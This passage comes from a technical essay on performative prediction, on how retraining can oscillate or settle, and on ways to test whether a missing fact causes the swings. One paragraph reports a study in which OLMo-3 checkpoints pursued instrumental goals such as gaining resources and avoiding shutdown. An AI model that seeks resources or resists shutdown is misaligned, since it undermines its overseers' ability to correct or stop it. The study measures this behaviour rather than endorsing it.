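ε is the most the data can change per unit of change in the model. The loss function determines γ, which measures how sharply it curves around its minimum, and β, which measures how quickly its slope can change. (These symbols are unrelated to the exploration rate and discount factor used earlier.) For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the constructed case, ε equals k, and the theorem gives exactly the threshold in the table. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold.

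A stable model need not be the best one. In another of their examples, a feature X is either −1 or 1, and the chance of an outcome is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where θ is the model's setting. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these values are 0.222 and 0.25. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that checking stability requires data from only one model, whereas finding the best model requires knowing how the world would respond to all the others.

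Later work relaxes the requirement that the model's influence be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on something the model cannot change, f\*, and partly on the model's own prediction f. With squared error and a penalty of weight δ on large predictions, each round gives

new f = (αf\* + βf)/(1 + δ)

where α and β are the strengths of the two influences. Unless the predictions start at the fixed point, they converge exactly when the size of β is below 1 + δ. A positive β describes self-fulfilling predictions, such as recommendations that people click because they rank highly. A negative β describes self-defeating ones, such as a traffic forecast that sends everyone onto the same quiet road. Swings need a negative β, and the reacting users correspond to β = −k. A penalty of δ = 1 on departures from the middle style would turn the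 growing swings at k = 1.5 into shrinking ones, because each round would multiply the deviation by −0.75.

Keeping old data can also reduce the oscillation. In the example with no stable point, suppose the model starts at 0 and trains on all outcomes so far instead of only the latest. Its predictions are then 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

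Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, go further by allowing a random mixture of models. They prove that if a learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a random choice among the models it has produced becomes stable, however abruptly the data respond. In the example, the mixture eventually consists mostly of models at or just below 1/2. The mixture resembles the random policies that provide a fixed point when no deterministic policy does. It is stable on average, but the guarantee allows the individual models to keep changing.

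Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that several learners competing to predict the same outcome can become unstable, and even chaotic, if their updates are too large.

These theorems don't give thresholds for real language models, whose loss functions lack the simple shape that Perdomo and colleagues assumed. The basic theory also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first, though Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the past matters. Hardt's analysis of language models covers a different loop, in which each model trains partly on the previous model's text. If 10% of the data in each round is fresh human text, the difference from the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round. The difference doesn't reverse, because the current model's text pulls the next model towards the current one.

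### Checkpoints, seeds and samples

A language model can give different answers at different times without a feedback loop causing the change. The answers may come from different checkpoints (saved stages of one training run), separate runs with different random seeds, or repeated sampling of one unchanged model. Only reversals across checkpoints or rounds of retraining could be aliased oscillation.

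*When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026) gives an example of variation between samples. A fine-tuned language model set the weights of a reward function for another learner, and one weight kept alternating between about 0.005 and 0.50. The paper attributes this to randomness in token-by-token sampling, which persisted even at a low temperature. The language model was not learning, even though the graph of the weight over time looks like an oscillating policy.

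Variation between seeds can be small. VAPO reached peak scores of 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, with no crashes. Three runs are too few to rule out rare failures, and similar peak scores do not show whether the policy oscillated during training.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often checkpoints of the open language model OLMo-3 pursued instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, on 76 tasks. This behaviour peaked at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 22% (17 tasks) at step 800, 17% (13 tasks) at step 1,375 and 12% (9 tasks) in the released model. With so few tasks, some of the differences could be chance. The behaviour also rose and fell once rather than oscillating repeatedly, and the study did not test whether missing information caused the change.

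Training can run smoothly for a long time. In *JustRL* (2025), the average reward of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from about −0.6 to 0.4 over 4,000 steps, with no interventions. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, moved between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training while the reward kept rising. Training was less stable in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), where extending a run caused a sudden drop in performance on a programming test. The researchers restored progress by updating the reference model and resetting the optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights. Neither step gave the model new information, which suggests a problem with the training procedure.

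Testing can also exaggerate small changes between checkpoints. Suppose a model gives a plain answer with probability 51% at one checkpoint and 49% at the next. If a tester always takes the more likely answer, the model appears to have reversed its behaviour. Drawing many samples would show a change of only 2 percentage points. A deep network's preferred action can also keep changing even when its behaviour cannot affect its training data, as seen in policy churn.

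### A test that could settle the question

The most direct test is to add the missing fact to the model's input and see whether the swings stop. The constructed case with k = 1.5 gives a clear prediction for four versions of the experiment:

| Version | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| User type hidden, users react | The style keeps swinging |
| User type in the input, users react | One stable style for each type |
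| Random label in the input, users react | The style keeps swinging |
| User type hidden, shares held at 50% | One stable compromise |

The random label is a control, in case the extra text stabilises training for an unrelated reason. Holding the shares fixed breaks the loop without giving the model any new information. If the swings stop both when the model is told the user's type and when the shares are fixed, the feedback loop is a good explanation. If they continue in all four versions, the cause is more likely to be noise, the critic or the size of the updates.

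Each version needs several seeds and many samples from every checkpoint. A simple measure, based on Hardt's model, is the ratio of each change in the model's predictions to the change before it. This ratio equals β/(1 + δ), and it is negative when the model reverses direction. In the constructed case with k = 0.5, the style moves by −0.15 and then by +0.075, a ratio of −0.5. But independent random errors around a constant value also give about −0.5 on average, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the comparison versions.

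For a multi-turn agent, the missing fact could be the folder where it saved a file, if that step has since dropped out of its input. Researchers could test the effect of the missing fact by adding only a one-line reminder of it to the shortened history. Restoring the whole history would be a weaker test because it would also lengthen the input and give the agent other information.

None of the language-model studies described above runs this test. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) comes closest, giving hidden information to the critic but not to the policy. In one task, the model filled in a Sudoku grid over many turns while the critic had access to the solution. Critics with hidden information led to higher reward than ordinary ones in all four experiments, with the largest gain in Sudoku. The experiments used λ = 1, where such a critic reduces noise without changing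 the average update, provided that its extra information does not depend on the token it is evaluating.

The policy's input never changed, so these results cannot show whether supplying a missing fact stops swings. A Sudoku solution would be a poor fact to test this with. The puzzle already determines the solution, so the policy is not missing any state, and giving it the solution would leave it nothing to solve.
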